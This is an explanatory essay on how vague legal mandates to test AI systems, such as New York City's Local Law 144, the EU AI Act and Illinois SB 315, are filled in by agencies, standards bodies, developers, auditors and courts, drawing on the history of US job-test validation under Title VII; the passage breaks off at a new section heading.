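# How vague statutory mandates to test AI systems get turned into concrete procedures

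## What testing laws say, what they leave open and who fills it in

A testing mandate is a provision of law that requires someone to test, assess, evaluate or audit a system. Legislators have long written such provisions for cars, voting machines and company accounts, and in the 2020s they began to write them for artificial intelligence. The AI provisions tend to be short. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), which covers software that screens job applicants, defines a "bias audit" in two sentences as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that must include testing for "disparate impact" (roughly, whether the tool favours one sex, race or ethnic group over another). The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that grade exams or sort job applications, to test them before sale "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds"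 (*Article 9*, European Commission consolidated text), but it doesn't specify the metrics or the thresholds. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires the largest AI developers to publish an account of how they assess catastrophic risk, to follow it, and to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance. California and New York already had similar laws, but neither requires a yearly audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

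An engineer could not carry out any of these instructions as written. Someone first has to decide which inputs to give the system, how to score its outputs, and what score is good enough. Open terms are the parts of a mandate that the legislature left undefined, and whoever defines them determines much of the law's effect.

### Eight things a mandate can leave open

Before anyone can run a legally required test, someone must settle eight questions: which systems the law covers, which property the test must measure, by what method, on what data, what result counts as a pass, who does the testing, what they must publish, and what happens if a system fails. The table shows how fully three legislatures answered these questions in their statutes. For the EU, the relevant text includes the European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, and *Article 43*, on who does the assessing.

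| Open term | New York City Local Law 144 | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Partly: tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion | Partly: a list of high-risk uses with uncertain edges | Yes: models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; audits only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Property | Yes: disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity | Named only: "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes: catastrophic risk, with casualty and damage figures |
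| Method | No | No | No: developers describe their own |
| Data | No | In general terms | No |
| Pass mark | No | No | No: developers set their own thresholds |
| Tester | "Independent auditor", undefined | Yes: the provider for most uses, an outside body for some | Yes: the developer tests, an independent auditor checks compliance |
| Publication | Yes: a summary of results | Partly: accuracy figures in the instructions for use | Yes: the framework, risk summaries, a redacted audit report |
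| After a failure | Fines for using an unaudited tool, nothing for a bad score | Penalties for breach, none tied to a set score | Fines for breach, including breach of the developer's own framework |

None of the three legislatures set a testing method or a pass mark, and only the EU addressed data. They were much more willing to specify the paperwork.

Some of the answers marked "yes" need qualification. SB 315 defines catastrophic risk fairly precisely, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But a developer can't directly test whether a model will contribute to harm on that scale, so it has to measure something else instead, such as how well the model answers questions about pathogens. The statute doesn't specify which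 substitute measures are acceptable.

It is also unclear which AI systems these laws cover. In 2023, experts working with the appliedAI Initiative reviewed 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively place nearly 40 percent of them in the Act's risk categories, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A month after the City Council passed the New York law, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *New York City's Groundbreaking New Law Will Require Audits of AI* (2021) that the law's definition "could capture innumerable technologies" and that it did not clearly answer what sort of audit employers needed.

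### Two firms obey the same law

Suppose a legislature passes a law with one operative line: test for safety before release.

Firm A writes 100 prompts, runs them through its chatbot and finds no unsafe answers. Firm B runs 10,000 prompts and finds 30 unsafe answers, a failure rate of 0.3%. Both firms publish their results. A newspaper comparing the two reports would probably call Firm A's product safer.

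The arithmetic does not support that. If a chatbot fails on a share *p* of prompts, and the prompts are independent draws from ordinary use, the chance that 100 in a row come back clean is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* = 2.95%, so a chatbot that fails on about 3 prompts in every 100 would still produce Firm A's clean report one time in twenty. The 2.95% is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound. Firm B's upper bound, on the same basis, is about 0.4%.

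Firm A's true failure rate could therefore be zero, or it could be about 3%, ten times the rate Firm B measured. A chatbot as faulty as Firm B's would get through Firm A's test without a failure about 74% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes the two products. Both firms complied, but Firm A's cleaner report is weaker evidence of how often its chatbot fails.

Adding a pass mark may make things worse. If an agency wrote "no observed failures" into the law, Firm A would pass, Firm B would fail, and other firms would learn to run fewer prompts. A better mark would be "95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%". A firm with no failures would then need about 300 prompts to pass, and Firm B would pass comfortably despite its 30 failures.

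Even that number means little until someone settles the other open terms, such as whether the prompts come from ordinary users or from people trying to break the chatbot, and whether "unsafe" includes a wrong drug dose or only instructions for a weapon. Firm A could use 10,000 easy prompts and outscore everyone else. Real tests have this problem too. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend.

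### Who answers, and in what kind of text

Several kinds of document fill the gaps in a testing law, and not all of them are binding. A rule is a binding text that an agency issues under powers a statute gives it. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), for example, defines an independent auditor, which the statute did not, as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on the matters in the audit. An employer that breaks the rule faces the same fines as one that breaks the statute. Guidance is an agency's non-binding statement of how it reads a law or rule, such as the question-and-answer sheet DCWP published that June, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A standard is a technical document, usually from a private body, that sets out requirements or methods. Following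 a standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a court requires it.

Evaluations and audits are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. An evaluation is a technical test of what a model or system does; Firm A and Firm B each ran one. An audit is a check against stated criteria by a party other than the developer or user, and it need not include an evaluation. Under SB 315, the auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, but the audit clause doesn't require the auditor to run any prompts on a model. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "audit" more broadly to include reviews by a firm's own staff, but adds that outsiders rarely see the results of such reviews and tend not to find them credible.

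Four kinds of body write these texts or give them meaning.

Agencies have the strongest claim to fill in the details, because their rules bind everyone the statute covers, but they are not quick. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021 with a start date of January 1, 2023, and DCWP did not adopt its final rule until April 2023. The usual explanation for delegating to agencies is that they have expertise legislators lack. Stiglitz adds in *Delegating for Trust* that legislators may also delegate because agency procedure makes the reasoning visible and therefore easier to believe. A U.S. federal agency making a rule must normally publish a proposal, take comments on it and be ready to defend its reasons in court. This second reason for delegating matters for testing laws, because an agency may know less about the technology than the firms it regulates.

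Standards bodies bring together engineers, many of them employees of the firms that will have to meet the standard. They can write in more technical detail than any legislature would attempt, but they work by consensus, which often takes years. Their standards are formally voluntary, but EU law gives legal weight to harmonised standards, the European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. A product that meets a cited harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means it counts as meeting the matching legal requirements. Harmonised standards can also affect who does the testing. As enacted in 2024, Article 43 of the AI Act let the provider of a biometric system do its own assessment if it had applied the harmonised standards, and required an outside body to do it if it had not. Drafters still have to connect the Act's legal vocabulary with what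 machine-learning researchers know how to measure, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) wrote *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* partly to help them do this. Drafters have some time, since the accuracy and robustness duties start in December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI under existing EU product laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

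Developers and the auditors they hire know the most and move the fastest. A developer can change its test in an afternoon. It has no public authority, but a statute can give it some. SB 315, for example, allows a fine of up to $1 million the first time a large developer fails to follow its own published framework. Because the developer writes the rules it can be fined for breaking, it has a reason to write them loosely. Auditors fill in open terms less visibly, by deciding what to examine. SB 315 requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Verma and colleagues describe AI auditing as a new field without the established tools and metrics of financial auditing. Auditors will therefore probably have to develop those standards and practices themselves during the first few years.

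Courts have the final say on what a statute means, but they rule only when somebody sues, often years after the test, and judges are generalists. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with government agencies that use AI, says courts can verify that an agency followed its procedures but not that the procedures were adequate. Expert witnesses may help a court assess adequacy in a lawsuit over a private firm's test. Under SB 315, however, only the state's Attorney General can sue, so no judge will rule on a developer's choice of threshold under that Act unless the Attorney General sues over it.

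### Should a legislature leave terms open at all?

The fullest treatment of the question, *Regulation as Delegation* (Bamberger, 2006), is older than any of these AI laws. Bamberger studied American rules on finance, data security and homeland security written after the Enron fraud and the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argued that a regulator who sets a broad goal and leaves firms to work out what it means gives them the power to "fill in the details", as Congress does with agencies when it passes a vague statute. In one example that closely resembles a modern AI law, the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2003 required investment advisers who vote their clients' shares to adopt policies "reasonably designed" to serve the clients' best interest. It declined to list approved procedures, saying that advisers varied too much.

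Bamberger thinks there are good reasons for doing this. Risk usually comes from several factors acting together, and a fixed list of checks covers some of them while drawing attention away from the rest. Regulators also know less about what happens inside a firm than the firm does. He borrows from contract economics the idea that, when the future is uncertain, it can be better to leave a term vague and assign the decision to whoever will have the best information later. The argument is strong for AI, since a test method written into Local Law 144 in 2021 would have predated ChatGPT.

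Fixed rules can also be gamed. Bamberger cites the sociologist Carol Heimer's work on a neonatal clinic, where a rule imposed extra administrative work whenever a newborn died before day 30. Staff focused on keeping babies alive until then, and long-term survival did not change. A developer could similarly game a fixed AI test with published prompts by training its model on those prompts.

The case against open terms begins with Firm A and Firm B, which did very different amounts of work under the same law and were treated alike. But precise drafting does not always prevent unequal treatment. Bamberger also cites John Braithwaite's comparison of nursing-home regulation in the United States and Australia, in which adding more and more detailed rules itself led to inconsistent application.

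A more stubborn problem is that a vague duty is hard to violate. Once a law asks a firm to use its judgment, Bamberger writes, "it makes little sense to speak about 'compliance with'" the law, and inspections and fines become less effective. The law trusts the firm with the decision because the firm knows more than the regulator, but that also keeps the regulator from checking how the firm decided. The firm also decides out of public view. If it chooses to test with 100 prompts, it doesn't have to propose the number, answer objections or explain its choice, as an agency would.

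Bamberger's most original claim is that this can happen without bad faith. Companies rely on routines that filter information so that people can get their work done, and those routines tend to filter out the signs of unfamiliar risk that the regulation was meant to make the company notice. He cites a survey of corporate directors taken after Enron's collapse, in which 45.9 percent said their organisation had no formal process for identifying risk and another 17 percent were not sure. He proposes to keep delegating to firms but to hold them to what administrative law requires of agencies, which is to give reasons, consider outside views and keep a record that someone else can review.

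This may not carry over fully to AI testing, because his cases are mostly American and mostly financial. He bases his account of company decision-making on organisational research, and he does not compare outcomes under vague rules with outcomes under precise ones. The article makes a good case that open terms can fail without anyone noticing, but it gives legislators no estimate of how often this happens.

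Much of the disagreement eases when each open term is considered separately. Changing technology is a strong reason to leave the method and the data open, but a weak reason to leave open who may test, what they must publish or what follows a bad result, since none of those depends much on the state of machine learning. The New York City Council, for example, left "independent auditor" undefined, though nothing about neural networks prevented it from defining the term. The pass mark is harder to classify. Setting one requires knowing what can be measured, but choosing between a 3% and a 0.3% failure rate also means deciding how much harm the public should tolerate, and legislators can hardly claim to lack the expertise for that decision.

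### Capture, drift and honest interpretation

When a testing law produces a weak test, critics often call it "capture". In the classic version of the idea, the economist George Stigler wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, a line quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). Daniel Carpenter and David Moss later defined the term more narrowly, as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly turned from the public interest toward the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in the New Rambler Review, reproduces this definition. Carpenter and Moss also complain that most people who allege capture never seriously try to establish cause and effect. In the book's conclusion, they treat capture as a matter of degree.

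A slightly different definition of capture is useful for testing laws. Capture occurs when regulated firms, or sellers of compliance services, shape a requirement to suit themselves at the expense of the law's stated purpose. The definition includes sellers because their interests can conflict with developers' interests. An auditing company, for example, may want a test that is long, expensive and compulsory, whether or not it finds anything. The definition refers to the law's stated purpose because "the public interest" is so hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes to address this difficulty by looking at the purposes written into statutes.

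A procedure drifts when it moves away from the law's stated purpose over time, whether or not anyone wanted it to. The clinic's 30-day rule is a small example, since nobody lobbied for babies to survive only until day 30. The company routines Bamberger describes would also produce drift.

Neither term fits every disappointing test. An agency has to choose some test, firms have information it needs, and the comment process lets them supply it. A meeting with lobbyists is therefore weak evidence of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* lists conditions that make capture more likely, among them fast-moving technology, a regulator that knows less than the industry, and concentrated wealth. AI meets all of them, which is a reason to look for capture in a particular rule but doesn't prove that it occurred.

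Four pieces of evidence together make a reasonable case for capture: a traceable change of text, a known beneficiary, harm to the law's stated purpose, and the lack of a better explanation such as cost or feasibility. For example, an agency implementing the one-line safety law might propose a test of 3,000 prompts, then require only 100 in the final rule after a trade association asks for that number. Anyone could trace the change by comparing the draft, the association's letter and the final rule. The association's members would benefit by saving money and publishing reports showing fewer failures. The law's purpose would suffer because a test with no failures would cap the likely failure rate at 3% instead of 0.1%.

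People who allege capture tend to overlook other explanations, such as cost. If a physician has to spend an hour judging each answer, 3,000 prompts require 3,000 hours of a physician's time, and a sensible official might have cut the number without receiving a letter from anyone. If software can grade the answers for a few dollars, cost doesn't explain the cut, and capture becomes the more likely explanation.

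Showing drift takes less evidence about people and more about changes over time. Suppose instead that the agency keeps its 3,000 prompts and publishes them. The prompts gradually end up in developers' training data and scores rise. Five years later, a perfect score is almost no evidence of how the chatbot treats a real user, though no text changed and nobody asked for anything. To show drift, an investigator would have to test the same chatbots on fresh prompts and compare the results with the official scores.

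## Defining a valid test through agencies and courts: job tests since 1964

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Section 703(h) lets an employer act on the results of "any professionally developed ability test", provided the employer doesn't design, intend or use the test to discriminate. Congress did not define the phrase, which could mean any test that a psychologist wrote, or only a test shown to pick out good workers. Over the next fourteen years federal agencies and the Supreme Court turned it into a detailed procedure, borrowing heavily from psychologists. In 2026 the Justice Department declared much of that procedure unlawful.

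### Two readings of one phrase

The phrase came out of a dispute over hiring tests at Motorola. A hearing examiner in Illinois had suggested that employers could never use standardised tests on which white applicants did better, and several senators feared that Title VII would prohibit such tests too. Senator Tower of Texas proposed an amendment to protect professionally developed tests. Senator Case of New Jersey, who was helping to manage the bill, objected that it would protect a test "whether it was a good test or not". The Senate rejected the amendment and two days later adopted a substitute from Tower, which is now law. The Supreme Court reviewed this history in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) and concluded that Congress had meant to protect only tests related to the job.

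The legislative history is mixed. In one memorandum, Case and his co-manager, Senator Clark, wrote that the purpose of Title VII was to promote hiring on job qualifications, which suggests that a test should measure them. But in an earlier memorandum they wrote that "an employer may set his qualifications as high as he likes", from which an employer could reasonably conclude that nobody would ask it to justify a test.

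The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that Title VII created to administer it, was the first body to choose between the readings. Its staff at first argued the point with one employer at a time, but employers who disagreed refused to settle. In August 1966 the EEOC issued guidelines that defined a professionally developed ability test as one "which fairly measures the knowledge or skills required by the particular job". Under the guidelines, a test did not qualify just because an expert had written it.

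The EEOC's 1966 definition did not explain how an employer could show that a test was fair. Its 1970 guidelines required data showing that scores were "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior". They also referred employers to the testing standards of the American Psychological Association (APA), which psychologists had written for their own profession. The EEOC took most of its method from the APA.

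### What the Supreme Court added

Duke Power ran a generating station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before 1965 it employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other operating departments. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees outside that department to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. It later let existing workers without a diploma transfer if they passed the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a short test of general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. In an earlier case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included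 these two.

Both tests were professionally developed in the ordinary sense. But the company had never studied whether they predicted performance at the plant, and white employees who had neither taken the tests nor finished high school were doing their jobs well. All eight Supreme Court justices who took part ruled for the workers. They held that a requirement that shuts out Black applicants is illegal, even without any intent to discriminate, unless the employer shows that it relates to job performance. The Court wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract".

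*Griggs* left open how good the employer's evidence had to be. The Supreme Court settled that four years later in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*. The case concerned a paper mill that required applicants for skilled jobs to score 18 on the Wonderlic and 100 on the Beta, both intelligence tests. Four months before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests, that is, to show that they measured what the jobs required. He spent half a day at the plant and designed a study, which plant officials ran without him. They compared the test scores of 105 employees, four of them Black, with two supervisors' rankings of who "did a better job".

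The trial court accepted the study. The Supreme Court checked it against the EEOC's 1970 guidelines and found four defects:

- The results were a patchwork, and the company had not analysed what skills each job needed, so it had no basis for applying results from one job to another. The Wonderlic came in two supposedly interchangeable forms. In one group of six woodyard workers, one form correlated perfectly with the supervisors' rankings and the other had a correlation of −0.25.
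- The supervisors had no definition of a "better job", so nobody could tell what they had ranked.
- Most of the employees in the study worked near the top of their job ladders, but the company used the tests to screen people entering at the bottom.
- The study covered experienced and almost entirely white workers, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

On the last point the Court quoted the APA's standards, under which it is "essential" to validate a test on people in the same situation as those who would take it. A reviewer of hiring software today might raise much the same objections to vague performance labels and test data that don't resemble the applicants.

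Justice Blackmun agreed with sending the case back to the trial court but thought the Court gave too much weight to the EEOC's guidelines. He wrote that they had "never been subjected to the test of adversary comment" and that the theories behind them were open to dispute. If judges applied them too rigidly, he warned, an employer would have to choose between an "impossibly expensive and complex validation study" and an informal racial quota. His procedural objection had merit, because an employer could now lose a lawsuit by failing to meet guidelines that were guidance rather than a rule and that drew on a private profession's document.

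### Three ways to validate a test

Other federal agencies had their own guidelines on job tests, and by the mid-1970s these conflicted with the EEOC's. In August 1978 the EEOC, the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. If a test or other selection procedure has an "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group, the Guidelines treat its use as discrimination unless the employer has validated it. They do not require a validation study for a procedure that has no adverse impact.

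The Guidelines accept three kinds of validation. For each kind, the table includes the number of items that the Guidelines call "essential" in a study's written record. The count comes from *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which is hostile to the Guidelines.

| Kind of validation | What the employer must show | Example | "Essential" items |
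|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Test scores predict or correlate with important work behaviour | Machine operators with higher scores make fewer errors | 34 |
| Content | The test is a representative sample of the job | A typing test for a typist | 19 |
| Construct | The test measures a trait, and the trait matters for success in the job | A test of spatial ability for a crane operator | 25 |

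Albemarle attempted a criterion-related study but skipped the first step, analysing the job. After that step, an employer decides how to measure good performance, perhaps by output, errors or supervisors' ratings. It then collects test scores and performance measures for the same people and calculates the correlation between the two. In a predictive study, it tests applicants and measures their performance after hiring them. In a concurrent study, which is quicker, it tests people who already do the job. Finally, the employer checks whether a correlation of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

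The last step is hard for a small employer. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to be about 0.2 with 100 workers but about 0.7 with eight. In Albemarle's study, a correlation of 0.50 between Beta scores and supervisors' rankings was significant for a group of laboratory and technical staff but not for a group of eight pulp-mill workers.

Content validation needs no correlation, so it suits small employers better, but the agencies don't let employers use it to defend a test of intelligence, personality or judgement. Without that limit, Duke Power might have defended the Wonderlic as a sample of the thinking its jobs required. Construct validation covers tests of such traits, but it takes more evidence, because the employer has to show that the test measures the trait and that the trait matters for the job.

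These categories came from psychologists. An APA committee described four kinds of validity in 1954, and the 1966 standards merged two of them, leaving the three that the agencies adopted. The profession's 1999 standards instead treat validity as a single question on which several kinds of evidence bear, but the agencies never rewrote the Guidelines to match. An agency can get expert content quickly by borrowing a professional standard, but it then has to keep up as the experts revise their views, which these agencies did not do for more than forty years.

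### The four-fifths rule and what it misses

Almost any selection procedure produces slightly different results for different groups, so the agencies needed a threshold for adverse impact. They took one from California, where the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission convened a panel of 32 professionals in 1971 to write guidelines on job tests. According to Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005), some members wanted a threshold of 70% and others 90%, and they compromised on 80%. The panel had no study showing that discrimination begins at that figure.

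The four-fifths rule uses an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's hiring-software audits use the same ratio.

The rule measures the size of a gap but takes no account of how many people the employer assessed. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 38 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76, so the employer fails. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician would calculate

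z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, p is the rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Here p is 0.44, the denominator is about 0.070, and z is 0.12/0.070, or about 1.7. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so this one is not. If the employer had picked two more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and it would have passed.

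Suppose a much larger employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.90, which passes comfortably. But the denominator has shrunk to about 0.0071, so z is about 7, and chance is no longer a believable explanation. If the employer had selected women at the same rate as men, it would have selected 500 more of them.

A procedure that treats both groups equally can also fail by chance. If an employer assesses 100 people from each of two groups, and every person has a 50% chance of selection, the impact ratio will fall below 0.8 about 12% of the time. With 10,000 people in each group, this would almost never happen.

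The rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates when selection rates are high. A screen that rejects 2% of one group and 20% of another has pass rates of 98% and 80%, which gives a ratio of 0.82. The screen satisfies the rule even though members of the second group are ten times as likely to be rejected.

Replacing the ratio with a significance test would create the opposite problem. If a hiring platform screened 10 million people from each group and passed 50% of one and 49.9% of the other, the difference would be statistically significant (z would be about 4.5), but few people would call it important. An agency needs both a significance test, to judge whether chance could plausibly explain a gap, and the ratio or another measure of size, to judge how much the gap matters.

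The agencies knew this, so the Guidelines allow a smaller gap to count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. They also allow a larger gap not to count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant. The 80% figure was easier to remember than these qualifications. Courts have generally paid more attention to statistical significance, and in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) the Supreme Court treated gaps of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect.

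Courts also disagreed with the agencies about which stage of hiring to measure. The agencies said they would generally not act against an employer whose selection process as a whole had no adverse impact. Connecticut made a similar argument after Black employees passed a written promotion exam at 68% of the white rate, because it had gone on to promote a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that those who failed the exam could still sue over it, even though the process as a whole had no adverse impact.

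### When courts accept the employer's own procedures

In *Albemarle* the justices looked closely at a company's evidence and rejected it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that judges in discrimination cases have often accepted employers' evidence without examining it closely. Under her theory of "legal endogeneity", the organisations a law regulates help to produce its meaning.

In her account, employers respond to a vague law by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend these structures to one another until most large employers have them and people come to regard them as what a responsible employer does. Employers then cite the structures in court, where judges first mention them, then treat them as relevant, and eventually take their existence as evidence that an employer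 did not discriminate, without asking whether they work. Unlike capture, this process requires no lobbying, because employers can shape what a law means just by settling on the same practices.

Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They sampled 1,024 federal district and appeals court decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. For each, they recorded whether the judge mentioned the employer's compliance structures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them, which meant accepting them without examining whether they were adequate. Deference became more common over the period. It was more likely when the plaintiffs lacked clout, and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on something that can't be observed directly, such as an employer's motive.

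The study is good evidence that judges' written reasoning changed. It can't show that deference caused employees to lose cases they should have won, because it had no independent measure of which employers had discriminated. Most disputes never produce a judicial opinion, and changes in which cases settled could have affected the trend. Some of the increase may also reflect changes in legal doctrine. In two 1998 cases, for example, the Supreme Court gave employers a partial defence to harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, which made policies and complaint procedures legally relevant.

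The theory also applies only indirectly to tests, since a grievance procedure is not a validation study. But it suggests a risk that judges could treat the existence of an AI audit report as proof of fairness. *Albemarle* suggests that written criteria are a partial remedy. The justices could reject the mill's study because they had such criteria to compare it with, including how to elicit supervisors' ratings and whom to test. Edelman's data don't show whether detailed criteria generally make judges less deferential, but it is hard to see how a judge could have found the study's defects with only the words "professionally developed" as a guide.

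### From "great deference" to Loper Bright

The EEOC's reading of section 703(h) mattered because judges accepted it. In *Griggs* the Supreme Court wrote that an enforcing agency's interpretation was "entitled to great deference", and that the Act and its history gave good reason to treat the guidelines as "expressing the will of Congress". In *Albemarle* the Court repeated the phrase "entitled to great deference", while acknowledging that the guidelines had not gone through the formal procedures for regulations.

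The Supreme Court soon deferred less to the EEOC. In *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert* (1976), it noted that Congress had never given the EEOC power to issue binding rules on what Title VII means, and said that courts should give the agency's guidelines only as much weight as their reasoning and consistency justified. Courts deferred more to many other agencies. Under *Chevron* (1984), a court had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered, even if the judge would have read it differently.

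*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a federal statute means. They may still consult an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has held it consistently. But an interpretation that "is not the best" "is not permissible", according to a line from the decision that the Office of Legal Counsel quotes.

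The most important part of the decision for testing laws is an exception that still lets Congress delegate a definition to an agency, either expressly or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then checks whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned its way to the result. A federal law requiring a "valid test, as the Commission shall define by rule" would therefore let the agency choose a method and a pass mark. If the law required only a "valid test", the agency's definition would be an informed opinion that a judge could reject. *Loper Bright* rests on a federal statute about judicial review, so it doesn't directly govern state and city agencies such as New York's.

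*Griggs* might well have been decided the same way under the new rule, since the EEOC adopted its reading only two years after Congress passed the Act and the justices thought the Act's legislative history supported it. The 34 documentation items would be harder to defend as the best reading of "professionally developed ability test", because nobody could derive them from the statute. An agency can now supply such detail with confidence only if Congress has told it to.

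### The Uniform Guidelines in late 2026

Most of the legal argument is now about a newer phrase, "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1991, in which Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII and set out three steps. An employee must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then "demonstrate" that the practice meets the quoted standard. If the employer does so, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity", so employers still needed the Guidelines to know what evidence would be enough.

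On June 9, 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the executive branch, concluded that the Guidelines violate both Title VII and the Constitution. Its main argument is that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others, so requiring a costly validation study whenever a gap appears gives employers a strong incentive to hire by race instead. Blackmun had raised a similar concern in 1975. The opinion also cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact suit.

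The opinion would replace validation with a much easier standard. An employer would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and many common requirements would be presumed job-related. Its examples include aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements, the two kinds of requirement Duke Power failed to justify in *Griggs*.

This is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act. The Act defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion, which places the burden of proof on the employer. A presumption of job-relatedness relieves the employer of most of that burden. Congress also stated that it was codifying the concepts of business necessity and job-relatedness from *Griggs* and the Court's other decisions before 1989, including *Albemarle*. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that a stricter reading would make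 the statute unconstitutional, and that an interpreter should avoid such a reading if another is fairly possible. It relies on recent Supreme Court decisions on housing and voting rights, but the Court has not applied them to Title VII in this way.

Federal agencies acted on the opinion quickly. In July the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations but kept its requirements that employment practices be job-related and rest on sound job analysis. A Labor Department rule that took effect on October 26 eliminated the federal contractor regulations that included the Guidelines, according to HR Daily Advisor. The EEOC added rescinding the Guidelines to its regulatory agenda and gave what the law firm Seyfarth called "very little information" about its reasons. By October it had sent the proposal to the White House for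 review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Guidelines remain formally in effect until the EEOC completes the rescission.

Federal enforcement had largely stopped before then. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and that September the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told staff in an internal memo to close pending disparate-impact charges by the end of the month. In October 2026 the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The law firm Littler counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues of all kinds in the fiscal year that ended in September. That was close to the previous year's number and part of a longer decline.

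Employees can still sue, because the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that such claims are among the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for AI hiring tools. She thinks Title VII is right to judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

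Employers will probably cite the Justice Department's arguments when they defend these suits, as the law firm Crowell & Moring predicted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But under *Loper Bright*, a judge deciding what "job related" means owes no automatic deference to the 2026 opinion or to the 1978 Guidelines, and *Griggs* and *Albemarle* are still binding precedent.

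## Writing an agency rule: New York City's audits of hiring software

Under the federal Guidelines, an employer whose test has a low impact ratio has to show that the test measures what the job requires. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) cited the Guidelines and used their ratio in its rule on hiring software, but didn't require employers to justify a low one. An employer in New York must publish the ratio but may keep using the tool however low the ratio is. Much of this followed from the statute, but DCWP also made its own choices over two drafts and a final rule.

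### From bill to statute

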